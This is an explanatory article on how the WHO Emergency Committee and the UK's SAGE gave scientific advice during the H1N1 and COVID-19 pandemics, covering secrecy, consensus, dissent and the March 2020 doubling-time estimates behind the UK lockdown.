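# Emergency scientific advice in the H1N1 and COVID-19 pandemics

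## The two pandemics and the bodies that gave advice

Emergency scientific advice is advice that governments and international organisations take from experts during a crisis. Two pandemics have tested it worldwide this century. The first, in 2009 and 2010, came from a new strain of influenza A (H1N1), which the press called swine flu. The second, COVID-19, came from a coronavirus that drew the world's attention in January 2020. Both times, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, and national governments called in outside scientists before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was. H1N1 was milder than many experts had feared, and critics accused WHO of overreacting. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and a public inquiry found that the UK had responded too late.

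### How emergency advice differs from ordinary assessment

Ordinary scientific assessment is slow on purpose. Referees spend months checking a result before publication, other groups then try to repeat it, and a panel weighs the whole literature only after that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, probably the best-known panel of this kind, takes five to seven years to complete each full round of reports.

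An emergency panel has days to give advice, and the studies it needs are often unfinished. In *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)*, an explainer from May 2020, the UK government acknowledged that its advisers' papers were "often compiled rapidly" and that some drew on preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. It warned that some of what it was publishing would already be out of date because of newer data.

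The early H1N1 figures show how hard such evidence is to interpret. Between late March and 1 June 2009, researchers in Mexico followed 899 people in hospital with the virus. Fifty-eight became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Many of the sick were young. *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the review of the response by a WHO committee under Harvey Fineberg, reports these figures and calls them alarming. But a study of hospital patients cannot show how many people caught the virus and stayed at home, and without that number nobody can work out the risk to an average infected person. In August 2009 advisers to the US president still thought 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths possible. The middle and top of that range proved about five times too high.

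Governments had to order vaccine around the middle of 2009, before the better estimate was available. If they ordered early, they risked paying for doses they would never use, but the world's factories could not make enough for everyone in time, so a country that waited risked going without. Advisers had to help governments decide using the evidence available at the time.

### The WHO Emergency Committee

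The International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 196 countries, set out WHO's role in such a crisis. Governments revised them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and the revision took effect in 2007. A country that detects an unusual outbreak must assess it with a standard checklist. If the outbreak might amount to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response.

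WHO's Director-General alone decides whether to declare an international public health emergency, but must first take advice. The current legal text, circulated in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), sets out the steps. The Director-General consults the affected country, then convenes an Emergency Committee, choosing its members from a standing roster of experts. They should include at least one expert nominated by that country. The Director-General sends them the agenda, the available information and any recommendations WHO proposes to issue. The members elect their own chair. The affected country's government may present its views to them but may not ask for a postponement.

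The committee then gives its views on three matters:

- whether the event is a PHEIC;
- which temporary recommendations WHO should issue, for example on travel, trade or surveillance;
- when the emergency has ended.

The committee's views go to the Director-General, who "shall make the final determination". This advice is one of five things the Director-General has to consider, along with the affected country's information, the checklist, the scientific evidence and an assessment of the risks to health and international traffic. The Director-General usually agrees with the committee but does not have to. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC over mpox although most of the committee's members had opposed it.

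The members are unpaid, as WHO's *Emergencies* (2019) explains, and their work continues after the declaration. Temporary recommendations lapse after three months, so the committee must meet at least that often to review the evidence. WHO had treated the committee's work in 2009 as a short consultation, but these repeated reviews extended it to sixteen months, during which WHO kept the members' names confidential.

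A PHEIC compels governments to do little, because the temporary recommendations that come with it are not binding and countries face no penalty for ignoring them. Throughout the H1N1 pandemic WHO advised against restricting trade, but several countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada. Fineberg's committee considered the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness of the Regulations. The Director-General decides whether to declare a PHEIC but can only advise on the response, and national governments still decide whether to close schools or buy vaccine.

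Member states have since added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect for most countries in September 2025. The basic procedure remains in use. In November 2026, for example, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after an Emergency Committee met.

### SAGE

National governments need different advice because they have to choose the measures. In the UK, this advice comes from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which first met in 2009 over H1N1. Before then, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, ministers heard from specialist committees either directly or through the government's chief scientific and medical advisers. SAGE was meant to give them a single, coordinated source of advice.

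SAGE has no standing membership. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, a senior official who reports to the head of the civil service, normally convenes and chairs it, and picks experts from universities, industry and government to suit the problem. In a health emergency, the Chief Medical Officer for England co-chairs. Sir Patrick Vallance and Sir Chris Whitty held these posts during COVID-19. The group's web page, *About us* (2024), lists activations for a volcanic ash cloud, the Fukushima nuclear accident, winter floods and a reservoir at risk of bursting, which all needed different experts.

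SAGE reports to COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Room and chaired by the Prime Minister or another senior minister. SAGE typically meets first, and the Chief Scientific Adviser then reports its conclusions to COBR. Roughly twenty officials observed each SAGE meeting on COVID-19. They could clarify a point or ask a question, but the debate was among the scientists.

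Smaller groups did much of the detailed work. SPI-M-O compared and combined epidemic models from several universities, and SPI-B advised on behaviour, such as how to help people follow the rules. NERVTAG, a permanent committee on new respiratory viruses, contributed its own risk assessments. Each group sent its agreed conclusions to SAGE.

Nobody had designed this arrangement for a long crisis. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report of the statutory UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), counted 105 SAGE meetings between January 2020 and February 2022, with more than 350 scientists taking part or contributing. This was SAGE's longest activation. It held 34 of those meetings by the beginning of May 2020, more than two a week.

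SAGE's link to ministers also weakened after the government set up new ministerial groups alongside COBR in mid-March 2020. Vallance told the Inquiry that for about two months it was "less clear how science advice was feeding into" these groups, although his advice still went straight to meetings in Downing Street. A simpler set of committees replaced the groups in May. Hallett concluded that a future SAGE needs one clear reporting line from the start.

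Formally, SAGE advises only on scientific matters and does not set policy. According to the government's explainer, ministers are "not beholden to what SAGE says", because they must also weigh economic and social evidence.

The WHO committee and SAGE separate advice from decisions in different ways. At WHO, a health official picks the experts, asks them questions largely set by the Regulations, and then makes the decision. In the UK, the official who picks the experts is also an adviser, and elected politicians decide, with many other things to consider. SAGE's questions are also more open-ended. Whether an outbreak is a PHEIC has a yes or no answer, whereas SAGE had to advise on how fast the virus was spreading, what various restrictions might do to it and whether people would comply. Such advice is closer to policy, and it is harder to tell afterwards which part of a decision came from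 the scientists.

### Other bodies

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the United States' federal public health agency. In April 2009, its laboratories identified the new H1N1 virus in samples from two children in California. Medicines regulators, such as the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and the European Medicines Agency, assess whether a vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks and continue to monitor its safety once it is in use.

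### H1N1, April 2009 to August 2010

Mexico had seen scattered outbreaks of flu-like illness since February 2009, which health officials first took for the tail of the normal season.

- 12 April 2009: Mexico confirmed an outbreak in La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people with more than 440 cases, and told WHO's regional office that it might constitute a PHEIC.
- 23 April: laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the Mexican and Californian viruses were genetically identical.
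- 25 April: the Emergency Committee met for the first time, by teleconference, and Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first PHEIC under the new Regulations.
- 27 April: the committee advised that the virus had spread too far to contain.
- 11 June: with cases in more than 70 countries, Chan declared a pandemic, the top phase on WHO's alert scale.
- Autumn 2009: the first vaccines arrived. By the time supplies were plentiful, public concern had faded in some countries and doses went unused, while many poorer populations had little or no vaccine at all.
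- 10 August 2010: Chan ended the emergency after the committee's ninth meeting.

In the UK, SAGE advised on H1N1 from May 2009 to January 2010.

### COVID-19, January 2020 to the vaccine rollout

China had reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in the city of Wuhan at the end of December 2019.

- 13 January 2020: NERVTAG held its first extraordinary meeting on the new virus.
- 22 January: SAGE held its first meeting on it, as a precaution. In Geneva the WHO Emergency Committee began two days of talks and split over whether to advise a PHEIC, and Tedros held off.
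- 30 January: the committee met again, and Tedros declared a PHEIC.
- 11 March: WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic.
- 23 March: Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the UK's first national lockdown.
- 2 December: the UK regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and the National Health Service began giving it six days later.

SAGE last met on COVID-19 on 10 February 2022.

### How severe each pandemic proved

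By August 2010 laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths from H1N1. Many other people died without being tested, and researchers led by the CDC later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. Most people who caught it recovered without hospital treatment, but those who died were much younger than is usual for flu. In the United States 87% of them were under 65.

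For COVID-19, WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) in 2020 and 2021. This is about 26 times the top of the H1N1 range, but the COVID-19 estimate covers two years and comes from a different method.

Judgments of the advice depended on how many people died in each pandemic. In April 2010, IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* reported that the mildness of H1N1 had left many people wondering whether someone had exaggerated the threat. Fineberg's committee rejected the charge that WHO had vastly overstated it, because "reasonable criticism can be based only on what was known at the time". Chan's statement on the day she declared the pandemic supports the committee. She said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least at first, and that the overwhelming majority of patients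 had mild symptoms. Governments did spend money on vaccine that went unused, but they had ordered it while the severity was still uncertain.

The 2020 response drew the opposite complaint. Prime Minister Starmer (2025), in *Thursday 20th November 2025*, told Parliament that Hallett had concluded that the response was repeatedly "too little, too late" and that the advice behind it lacked proper economic and social modelling.

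The two verdicts, of too much alarm in the first pandemic and too little in the second, concern different bodies. The first was aimed mainly at WHO, for how it described a virus and when it declared a pandemic, while the second concerns how the UK government reached its decisions. The defence that critics are judging with hindsight is also weaker for the second. Advisers had very little to go on in both the spring of 2009 and January 2020. But Hallett also found that lessons went unlearnt and mistakes were repeated, and by the autumn of 2020 ministers and their advisers had a first wave to learn from.

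## Four views of how emergency advice should be given

Scientists, officials and ministers drew different lessons from H1N1 and COVID-19 about how a government should take scientific advice in an emergency. Some want a small group to advise in private and give leaders one agreed answer. Others want advisers to publish their names, evidence and minutes during the crisis. Some want several competing groups, with ministers told where they disagree. Others are less concerned with the committee than with how its advice is used, because they think only elected politicians should weigh deaths from a virus against lost schooling or lost jobs. Many hold more than one of these views.

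### One agreed answer, given in private

By June 2010 the WHO Emergency Committee had been advising on H1N1 for more than a year, but outsiders knew the name of only one of its sixteen members, the chair. *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) had just reported in the medical journal BMJ that some of WHO's flu advisers had taken money from drug companies. In *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010), Margaret Chan wrote that WHO had withheld the names to protect the experts "from commercial or other influences", and that the members had welcomed this. WHO also wanted to shield them from political pressure, according to *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

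The committee was an obvious target for lobbying. Governments around the world had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic, so advice from sixteen people could set off very large purchases. A company that knew who they were could have approached them one by one. According to a contemporary summary by the health policy organisation KFF, Chan promised to release the members' names and any declared interests at the appropriate time. WHO also opened its records of every meeting to Fineberg's review committee. The temporary secrecy therefore kept lobbyists from reaching the advisers while they were still giving advice, without preventing independent examiners from checking it.

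During COVID-19, advisers' safety also became a concern. Whitty thought governments should normally publish scientific advice, but he told Hallett that naming the scientists could expose them and their families to attack, and that the best ones might then refuse to help. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which runs SAGE's secretariat, told the Inquiry about a press survey of government advisers in late 2021, which found that three quarters had received significant abuse, ranging from online attacks to death threats.

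Privacy also lets people speak freely. SAGE did not attribute comments to individuals, and it asked participants not to describe its discussions to the media, partly so that the officials who had requested the advice would get it before the press. Under those rules, a scientist can suggest an idea, hear colleagues' objections and drop it without embarrassment.

The argument for a single answer is separate from the argument for privacy. Sir Jonathan Nguyen-Van-Tam (2023), a deputy chief medical officer for England until 2022 who had also sat on SAGE during H1N1, made the case for a single answer best in his witness statement to the Inquiry. If the chief advisers gave a range of opinions, a prime minister with no scientific training could not choose between them and would ask the advisers which one to believe. The country would then act on one person's view. If a committee debates the matter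 first and its chairs sum up the outcome, the prime minister gets a view that many experts have tested. On this account, a single answer draws on more opinions than a list would. Nguyen-Van-Tam could not think of a workable alternative.

Committees can also check whether estimates differ because of a real disagreement or because of different data, which a minister looking at the same numbers could not do. The university groups in SPI-M-O ran their models separately. When one group's estimate differed noticeably from the rest, the others asked why, and sometimes found that it came from different data or assumptions. If the estimate still looked sound, SPI-M-O stated less confidence in its answer to reflect the disagreement.

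Emergency advice also has to be given quickly. Vallance and Whitty often went straight from SAGE to a meeting of COBR, where they had to say at once what the science showed. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response to H1N1 in 2010, had recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

### Named advisers and published evidence

By April 2020, SAGE had been meeting for three months and the government had not said who was on it. Anne Glover, president of the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, told Channel 4 News that she could see no reason for the secrecy. She said that openness is "the way you ensure trust in what you are doing", as the BMJ reported in *Covid-19* (2020).

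In 2020 the government closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home, but it could not police every household. The measures worked only if most people chose to comply, which Hallett thought depended on their trusting the government and understanding its reasons. John Edmunds, an epidemic modeller who sat on SAGE, told her that secrecy leads people to speculate, and that speculation easily turns into distrust of the government's aims. Cohen and Carter had made a similar point about H1N1, arguing that the Emergency Committee's anonymity fed conspiracy theories about the vaccine contracts, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010).

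Outsiders can also spot mistakes, but only if they can see the work. On 24 April 2020 the Guardian published a list of people who had attended SAGE. Vallance told reporters that at least four people from Public Health England, the government's health protection agency, came to every meeting. Allyson Pollock, a public health doctor, answered that these were mostly microbiologists, who study viruses in patients. She thought SAGE had too few specialists in the separate field of stopping outbreaks as they spread through a community, a criticism nobody could have made so precisely without the names.

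The same goes for evidence, because a committee of a few dozen people will miss things that thousands of scientists reading the same papers might notice. GO-Science told the Inquiry that openness was the best protection against groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Dame Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, said its mantra had become "tell me why I am wrong", and publication lets people outside the committee do that too.

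Steven Miles, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, argued that international advice has a special need for openness because many countries have too few experts to check what WHO tells them and have to rely on it. He wanted WHO to disclose its experts' interests and the data behind its recommendations. Some of the flu advisers had declared their industry ties in medical journals, but he pointed out that a health official in Thailand or Nepal might have no access to those journals. Fiona Godlee, the BMJ's editor, called on WHO to publish the committee's membership and its conflicts of interest.

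In spring 2020 Sir David King, the UK's Chief Scientific Adviser from 2000 to 2007, brought together a separate group of scientists, Independent SAGE, to give advice in public.

### Competing groups and recorded dissent

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, thought SAGE and its sub-groups cared too much about agreement and too little about minority views. He belonged to SPI-M-O, a SAGE sub-group, and to the Scottish Government's advisory group, but he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had never attended SAGE.

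Woolhouse objects to giving ministers a single answer because any account of an epidemic makes some measures look natural and leaves others out. A minister who reads only one account will choose among the measures it suggests, and will not learn that other competent scientists would have framed the problem differently. In a passage that Hallett quotes, Woolhouse wrote that a single view gives policymakers "an overly limited set of options" and so steers them along a particular route, whether or not anyone intends it.

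Edmunds said that SPI-M-O spent little time modelling a lockdown in early March 2020 because its members could not tell whether such a radical step was politically acceptable. He later thought they should have spent more, but he did not blame consensus for leaving the option largely unexplored. Supporters of competing groups could argue that a second team might have modelled a lockdown in time if it had guessed differently about the politics or not guessed at all.

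Competition also makes up for a weakness in how governments find experts in a hurry. Vallance acknowledged to Hallett that organisers tended to appoint scientists they already knew. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said researchers from two London institutions dominated SPI-M-O, and that its advice was less robust as a result. People who have worked together for years are likely to share assumptions, and may not notice.

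*The lockdown files* (Nelson, 2022), a Spectator magazine interview with Rishi Sunak, who was Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK's finance minister) during the pandemic, gives a later example of analysis from outside the advisory system. When the Omicron variant spread in December 2021, SAGE gave ministers scenarios in which deaths could reach 6,000 a day without another lockdown. The bank JP Morgan, using South African data, suggested that British hospitals would cope. Ministers circulated its analysis, and the cabinet decided against a lockdown. Nelson estimates that the 6,000 figure was about twenty times too high.

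Some supporters of this view want rival committees, but others would settle for a record of who disagreed and why. Arlene Foster, who was First Minister of Northern Ireland for more than the first year of the pandemic, told the Inquiry that the politicians who have to decide are entitled to understand the basis for dissenting views.

### Elected politicians weigh the harms

An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure will prevent, but can't work out how many weeks of lost schooling one prevented death is worth, because that depends on what people value. Somebody has to make that choice for everyone, and in a democracy it should be someone voters can remove.

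Boris Johnson told Hallett that, after talking to Whitty on 28 February 2020, he realised that science could guide the government, but that many of the choices ahead raised moral and political dilemmas so hard that "only elected politicians could take them". The scientists agreed. Vallance said that "science advisers advise and ministers decide". When officials asked Nguyen-Van-Tam whether elite athletes should get vaccines early, he replied that there were no clinical grounds for it and that the decision was political.

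The rule on social distancing shows how the division is supposed to work. On 4 June 2020 SAGE advised that standing one metre from another person carried two to ten times the risk of standing two metres away, though with considerable uncertainty. Many businesses could not survive with customers two metres apart. SAGE did not try to weigh the two harms against each other, and GO-Science maintained that it would have been neither appropriate nor possible for SAGE to do so. Johnson announced the reduction to one metre on 23 June. The reasons given in the government's published review included both the extra risk of infection and the "severe economic costs" of the old rule.

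While campaigning to lead the Conservative Party, Sunak complained in the Spectator that ministers had too often failed to do their part. The Imperial College team openly said that its model, which preceded the first lockdown, left out the social and economic harm of suppressing the virus. Sunak said that nobody else in government worked it out either. He said that ministers did not discuss missed medical appointments or the growing hospital backlog, and that he met silence when he raised the harm to children out of school. SAGE had no economic counterpart, so according to Nelson, whoever wrote its minutes set national policy.

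Sunak also found that he could not question the advice properly. He asked for one page listing a model's key assumptions, the reasons for each and how the results would change if the assumptions were wrong. He said he never got it during the first year. A Treasury official who listened to SAGE's meetings told him that people had disagreed with conclusions that the minutes presented as settled.

He said that lockdown might have been shorter and that the government might have treated schools differently, but he did not say that lockdown had been a mistake. He did not want to blame officials. "We are elected to run the country, not to blame someone else," he said, and he thought ministers should build any machinery that was missing. He agreed with Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, that SAGE should have reported to a higher committee able to weigh the social and economic effects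 as well. He also thought leaders should tell the public about the trade-offs from the start.

### Which views fit together

These views are largely compatible, and GO-Science defended three of them at once in its closing submission to the Inquiry. It wanted SAGE to give ministers one short agreed statement, to publish that statement with the detailed papers behind it, and to leave every decision to elected politicians. The short statement gives busy ministers a usable answer, and the papers let any scientist who doubts it read the evidence. If everyone understands that SAGE only advises, ministers can publish its advice and still decide differently.

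Chan and her critics also disagreed less than they seemed to. Both sides expected the advisers' names to become public, but they disagreed about whether this should happen during the emergency or after it. The timing matters because lobbyists have most reason to approach advisers during an emergency, which is also when the public has most reason to ask who the advisers are. Whitty's compromise is to publish the advice promptly but be more careful with names.

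Elected control is compatible with any way of organising the experts. Sunak wanted to hear more dissent so that he could make better decisions. Nguyen-Van-Tam wanted a single answer and feared that adding economists would make SAGE disjointed. That concern is a reason to weigh the economy at a level above SAGE, as O'Donnell proposed.

The views hardest to reconcile are those favouring a single answer and those favouring competing groups. Hallett recommended that a committee state how confident it is, record its doubts and set out several options. But a single committee would still draw up those options, which worried Woolhouse. Nguyen-Van-Tam worried that if rival groups each advised the prime minister directly, the prime minister would have to choose between experts. SPI-M-O's method is a partial answer, because its teams worked separately before comparing results, which made agreement between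 them more meaningful. This method is easier to use for estimating how fast a virus is spreading than for advising on what to do about it.

That leaves several questions on which the record of the two pandemics can help:

- Can a committee agree on one answer quickly enough, and does it lose important doubts on the way?
- Does keeping advisers' names secret protect them from industry, or does it hide ties they already have?
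- How sure should advisers be before they raise the alarm, given that both a false alarm and a late one do harm?
- How soon can a government publish names, minutes and evidence without endangering its advisers or tying ministers' hands?
- Do rival groups give leaders better options, or just a chance to pick the advice they wanted anyway?
- Where does advice end and a political decision begin, and who answers for the result?
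- If elected leaders have the last word, what stops them from changing the advice itself?
- When expert bodies in different countries judge the same evidence differently, should they try harder to agree?

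## How SAGE reached agreed advice, and whether it was too slow

In response to Hine's 2010 review, SAGE began giving ministers one agreed statement. Ten years later, it had to do this while COVID-19 cases were doubling in less than a week, so any time its scientists spent reaching agreement allowed the virus to spread further.

### From a question to a set of minutes

Most advice began with a commission, a formal question from officials. In the first months of 2020, most commissions came from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that also served COBR. One example is the Department of Health and Social Care and SAGE's *SAGE discussion on London lockdown, 18 March 2020* (2020). The secretariat had asked both bodies for the health and behavioural science on tighter social distancing, up to and including a lockdown.

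The sub-groups then worked on the question. SPI-M-O's members also often ran analyses that no official had requested and brought them to the group for discussion.

Many commissions were badly framed. Vallance told Hallett that the government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and that requests to model very specific scenarios overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Sir Peter Horby, who chaired NERVTAG, sometimes received questions from Public Health England that were too broad. Lucy Yardley, a co-chair of SPI-B, said some questions were so poorly formulated that her group had to clarify or change them before it could start. Departments also bypassed the secretariat and approached sub-groups directly, sometimes with what Catherine Noakes, who chaired the environmental modelling group, called "almost impossible timescales". Whitty later thought that senior scientists and policymakers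 should have sorted all the requests in one place from the beginning. GO-Science and the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce set up a system to sort and track them in the summer of 2020, after the first wave.

For questions about the size or speed of the epidemic, SPI-M-O compared models from Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and elsewhere, and sent SAGE a short consensus statement. SAGE debated it alongside the work of the other sub-groups. After each meeting, the secretariat in GO-Science drafted minutes in the form of an agreed statement, which was SAGE's official written advice. Vallance and Whitty signed off the minutes, and officials circulated them across government.

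Whitty described the aim as a central view of the science, with the spread of opinion around it where that mattered. McLean told Hallett that a consensus position is "not the same as reaching a compromise view". If, for example, one team finds that cases are doubling every three days and another finds every seven, a compromise of five might match neither team's data. The group should find out why the estimates differ and, if it can't, report both.

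### What two days cost

Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching consensus delayed advice by "at most two calendar days". Hallett thought the delay worthwhile because ministers received a single view that several disciplines had worked out together.

The effect of a two-day delay depends on how fast the epidemic is growing. In two days, infections rise by about 32% if they double every five days, and by about 59% if they double every three. Such a delay is serious if ministers are waiting only for advice before they act. In practice they did not have to wait for the minutes, because Vallance and Whitty briefed the Prime Minister in person.

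Medley's figure is one participant's estimate, and it covers only the time spent reaching agreement, not the days sub-groups lost fixing bad questions. It also doesn't reflect cases where a group quickly agrees on a number that turns out to be wrong, which is closer to what happened in March 2020.

### The doubts that the minutes left out

Some SAGE minutes, such as those of 4 November 2020, stated how confident the group was in a finding, but most did not. Whitty told Hallett that SAGE should have been more disciplined from the beginning about stating whether its confidence was high or low. Without these ratings, a minister could not tell a finding the scientists were confident in from their best guess.

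The minutes also left out minority opinions, which Woolhouse thought might have made the scientists look more united than they were. Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, but said that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the Prime Minister, and that officials who had observed the meeting could tell ministers about any disagreement. Hallett noted that the briefings helped only people who attended or saw a note of them, and she was not sure that officials generally felt able to challenge the minutes. Sunak did learn of disagreements through a Treasury official who listened in, but a chancellor should not have to rely on this arrangement.

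The equivalent groups in Scotland and Wales also aimed for consensus, but they said in their advice when they had not reached it. Hallett thought that recording every variant of opinion would have taken much too long in a crisis. That is probably right, but a committee can give a confidence rating, or note that two members read the data differently, in a few words.

Some options never reached the debate because of earlier choices about what to model. Edmunds said SPI-M-O modelled lockdown late because it did not know whether politicians would accept one. Hallett put much of the blame on the government, which had not told its advisers clearly what it was trying to achieve or what it had ruled out. She found that this made them conservative about which measures they modelled. From December 2020 the head of the Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O, and Edmunds said the modellers then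 had a better idea of what policies were conceivable.

### SAGE's advice, late February to 23 March 2020

On 27 February SAGE discussed a reasonable worst case in which 80% of the population caught the virus and about 1% of those infected died. A reasonable worst case is the worst outcome that could realistically occur without countermeasures, and governments use it for planning. SAGE was not predicting those deaths, and it did not yet know how far the virus had spread. On 2 March SPI-M-O judged it "highly likely" that the virus was already spreading between people in the UK. Dawn's *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus* (2020) opened with that judgement and went on to describe how slowly the scientists had warned of the danger.

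SAGE's early advice was as much about when to introduce restrictions as which ones to introduce. On 5 March it supported asking people with symptoms, and their households, to stay at home within one to two weeks rather than immediately. The advisers believed they could introduce each restriction when it would do the most good. Triggle reports in *Scientific advice likely to face scrutiny* that Vallance later said they had been "wrong" about this, and that key advisers admitted they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading.

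On 10 March SAGE thought the UK had perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 cases and was four to five weeks behind Italy. One participant passed on reports from doctors in northern Italy who had to choose which patients got a ventilator. The participant recalled in a book, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) took into evidence, that the UK was "already more stricken than anyone had realised".

Hallett found that containment, the policy of tracing and isolating each case, had failed by 12 March. She found that the experts did not advise dropping it because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. According to the BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, she also found that Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait until WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. Hallett called this "the wrong approach". It is a rare case in this period where she attributed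 a delay to an adviser's judgement rather than to missing data.

On 13 March SAGE noted that the data reaching its modellers were five to seven days old. It now believed that the country had more cases than it had thought and might be further into the epidemic, but it still expected the same overall course. On 16 March it changed its advice. The minutes of the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus* (2020) cite accumulating data, including on intensive care capacity, and advise ministers to introduce more social distancing "as soon as possible". That day Johnson asked people to avoid non-essential contact and whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. On 18 March SAGE advised closing schools as soon as practicable.

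By 20 March the outlook was worse. In its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), SPI-M-O reported that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days. It thought London would very likely run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month even if ministers acted that day, because new measures would take two to three weeks to reduce admissions. *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) records that on 23 March SAGE put the doubling time for intensive care patients at three to four days. Johnson announced the lockdown that evening.

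Vallance gave MPs a simpler account in July 2020, quoted in the blog julesandjames (2023). He said the advice changed in mid-March because the modellers saw that the epidemic was doubling every three days "instead of six or seven days". But on 18 March, two days after SAGE changed its advice, Whitty sent the Prime Minister a paper on protecting London that still assumed doubling every five to six days (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). SAGE seems to have called for faster action before it revised its agreed estimate of the doubling time.

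### Why the doubling time mattered so much

Infections that double every *d* days multiply by 2 to the power *t*/*d* over *t* days. Over 14 days, they grow about 7-fold if they double every five days and about 25-fold if they double every three. A minister who is told the doubling time is five days when it is actually three will therefore expect less than a third of the infections there will be after two weeks.

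Whitty's London paper shows what this meant for hospitals. London had 800 intensive care beds and COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them, so three doublings would fill the rest. That would take 15 days if the number of patients doubled every five days, the figure in the paper, but only nine days if it doubled every three.

Several estimates of the doubling time circulated at once. SAGE's secretariat gave 4.6 days in a paper comparing the new virus with pandemic flu, *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2024), which the Inquiry later released. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial modellers, had said five days in public. On 17 March the ITV journalist Robert Peston (2020) reported, in *Government coronavirus measures based on infection doubling rate of four days*, that Ferguson had told him he had misspoken and that his baseline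 implied 4.3 days. *UK predictions for SAGE*, a paper of 20 March, used a shorter time of 2.77 days.

The table applies each figure to the same two questions, on the assumption that growth stays constant.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 14 days | Days to fill London's 800 beds from 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-March, as Vallance recalled it (julesandjames) | 6–7 days | 4- to 5-fold | 18–21 |
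| SAGE secretariat, undated | 4.6 days | 8-fold | 14 |
| Ferguson, 17 March (Peston) | 4.3 days | 10-fold | 13 |
| Whitty, 18 March | 5–6 days | 5- to 7-fold | 15–18 |
| SPI-M-O, 20 March, intensive care cases | 3–5 days | 7- to 25-fold | 9–15 |
| *UK predictions for SAGE*, 20 March | 2.77 days | 33-fold | 8 |

The secretariat and Ferguson both assumed that each infected person passed the virus to 2.4 others on average. They got different doubling times because the result also depends on the time between one infection and the next. The doubling time is roughly that gap multiplied by ln 2/ln 2.4 (about 0.8), so a gap of 6.5 days gives a doubling time of about 5.1 days, and a gap of 5.5 days gives 4.4. The secretariat marked both its transmission figure and its doubling time as "assumed for the UK". In early March the scientists had too few British cases to measure growth well, so they relied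 on what they knew of the virus from elsewhere.

The intensive care figures were better evidence, but they came late because patients reach intensive care some weeks after infection. The growth that SPI-M-O saw on 20 March largely reflected infections from around the start of the month, so the virus had probably been spreading that fast for some time before hospital figures showed it.

HuffPost's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy* puts more of the blame on the committee. It reports complaints from members of SPI-M that some modelling groups had more influence over the consensus than others. Imperial's report of 16 March used a doubling time of more than five days, which the article calls far too slow, and that figure "seems to have dominated proceedings". If the complaint is right, the process did harm that Medley's two days do not include, because one team's assumption became the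 agreed answer. The article also says that SPI-M later adopted better ways of combining its models. However, the members who complained are unnamed, and their teams' separate estimates from early March would be much stronger evidence.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

In June 2020 Ferguson told MPs that locking down a week earlier could have halved the UK's death toll (Lawless, 2020, *UK scientist*). The toll then stood at more than 41,000 confirmed deaths. Ferguson acknowledged that he was judging with hindsight. He said that about 1,500 infected travellers had arrived undetected from Spain and Italy in early March, according to a press report reposted by East Devon Watch (*Lockdown a week earlier ‘would have halved coronavirus death toll’*, 2020).

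Hallett adopted a version of this estimate in November 2025. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48% of deaths in the first wave. The figure does not cover the rest of the UK or the later waves.

The figure comes from a model that Ferguson's team published in 2021. The researchers simulated how the virus spread through the community and care homes in each English region, and adjusted the model until it reproduced the actual deaths, hospital admissions and antibody surveys. They then simulated the first wave again with lockdown a week earlier. Estimated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (uncertainty range 15,900 to 38,400), so an earlier lockdown might have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

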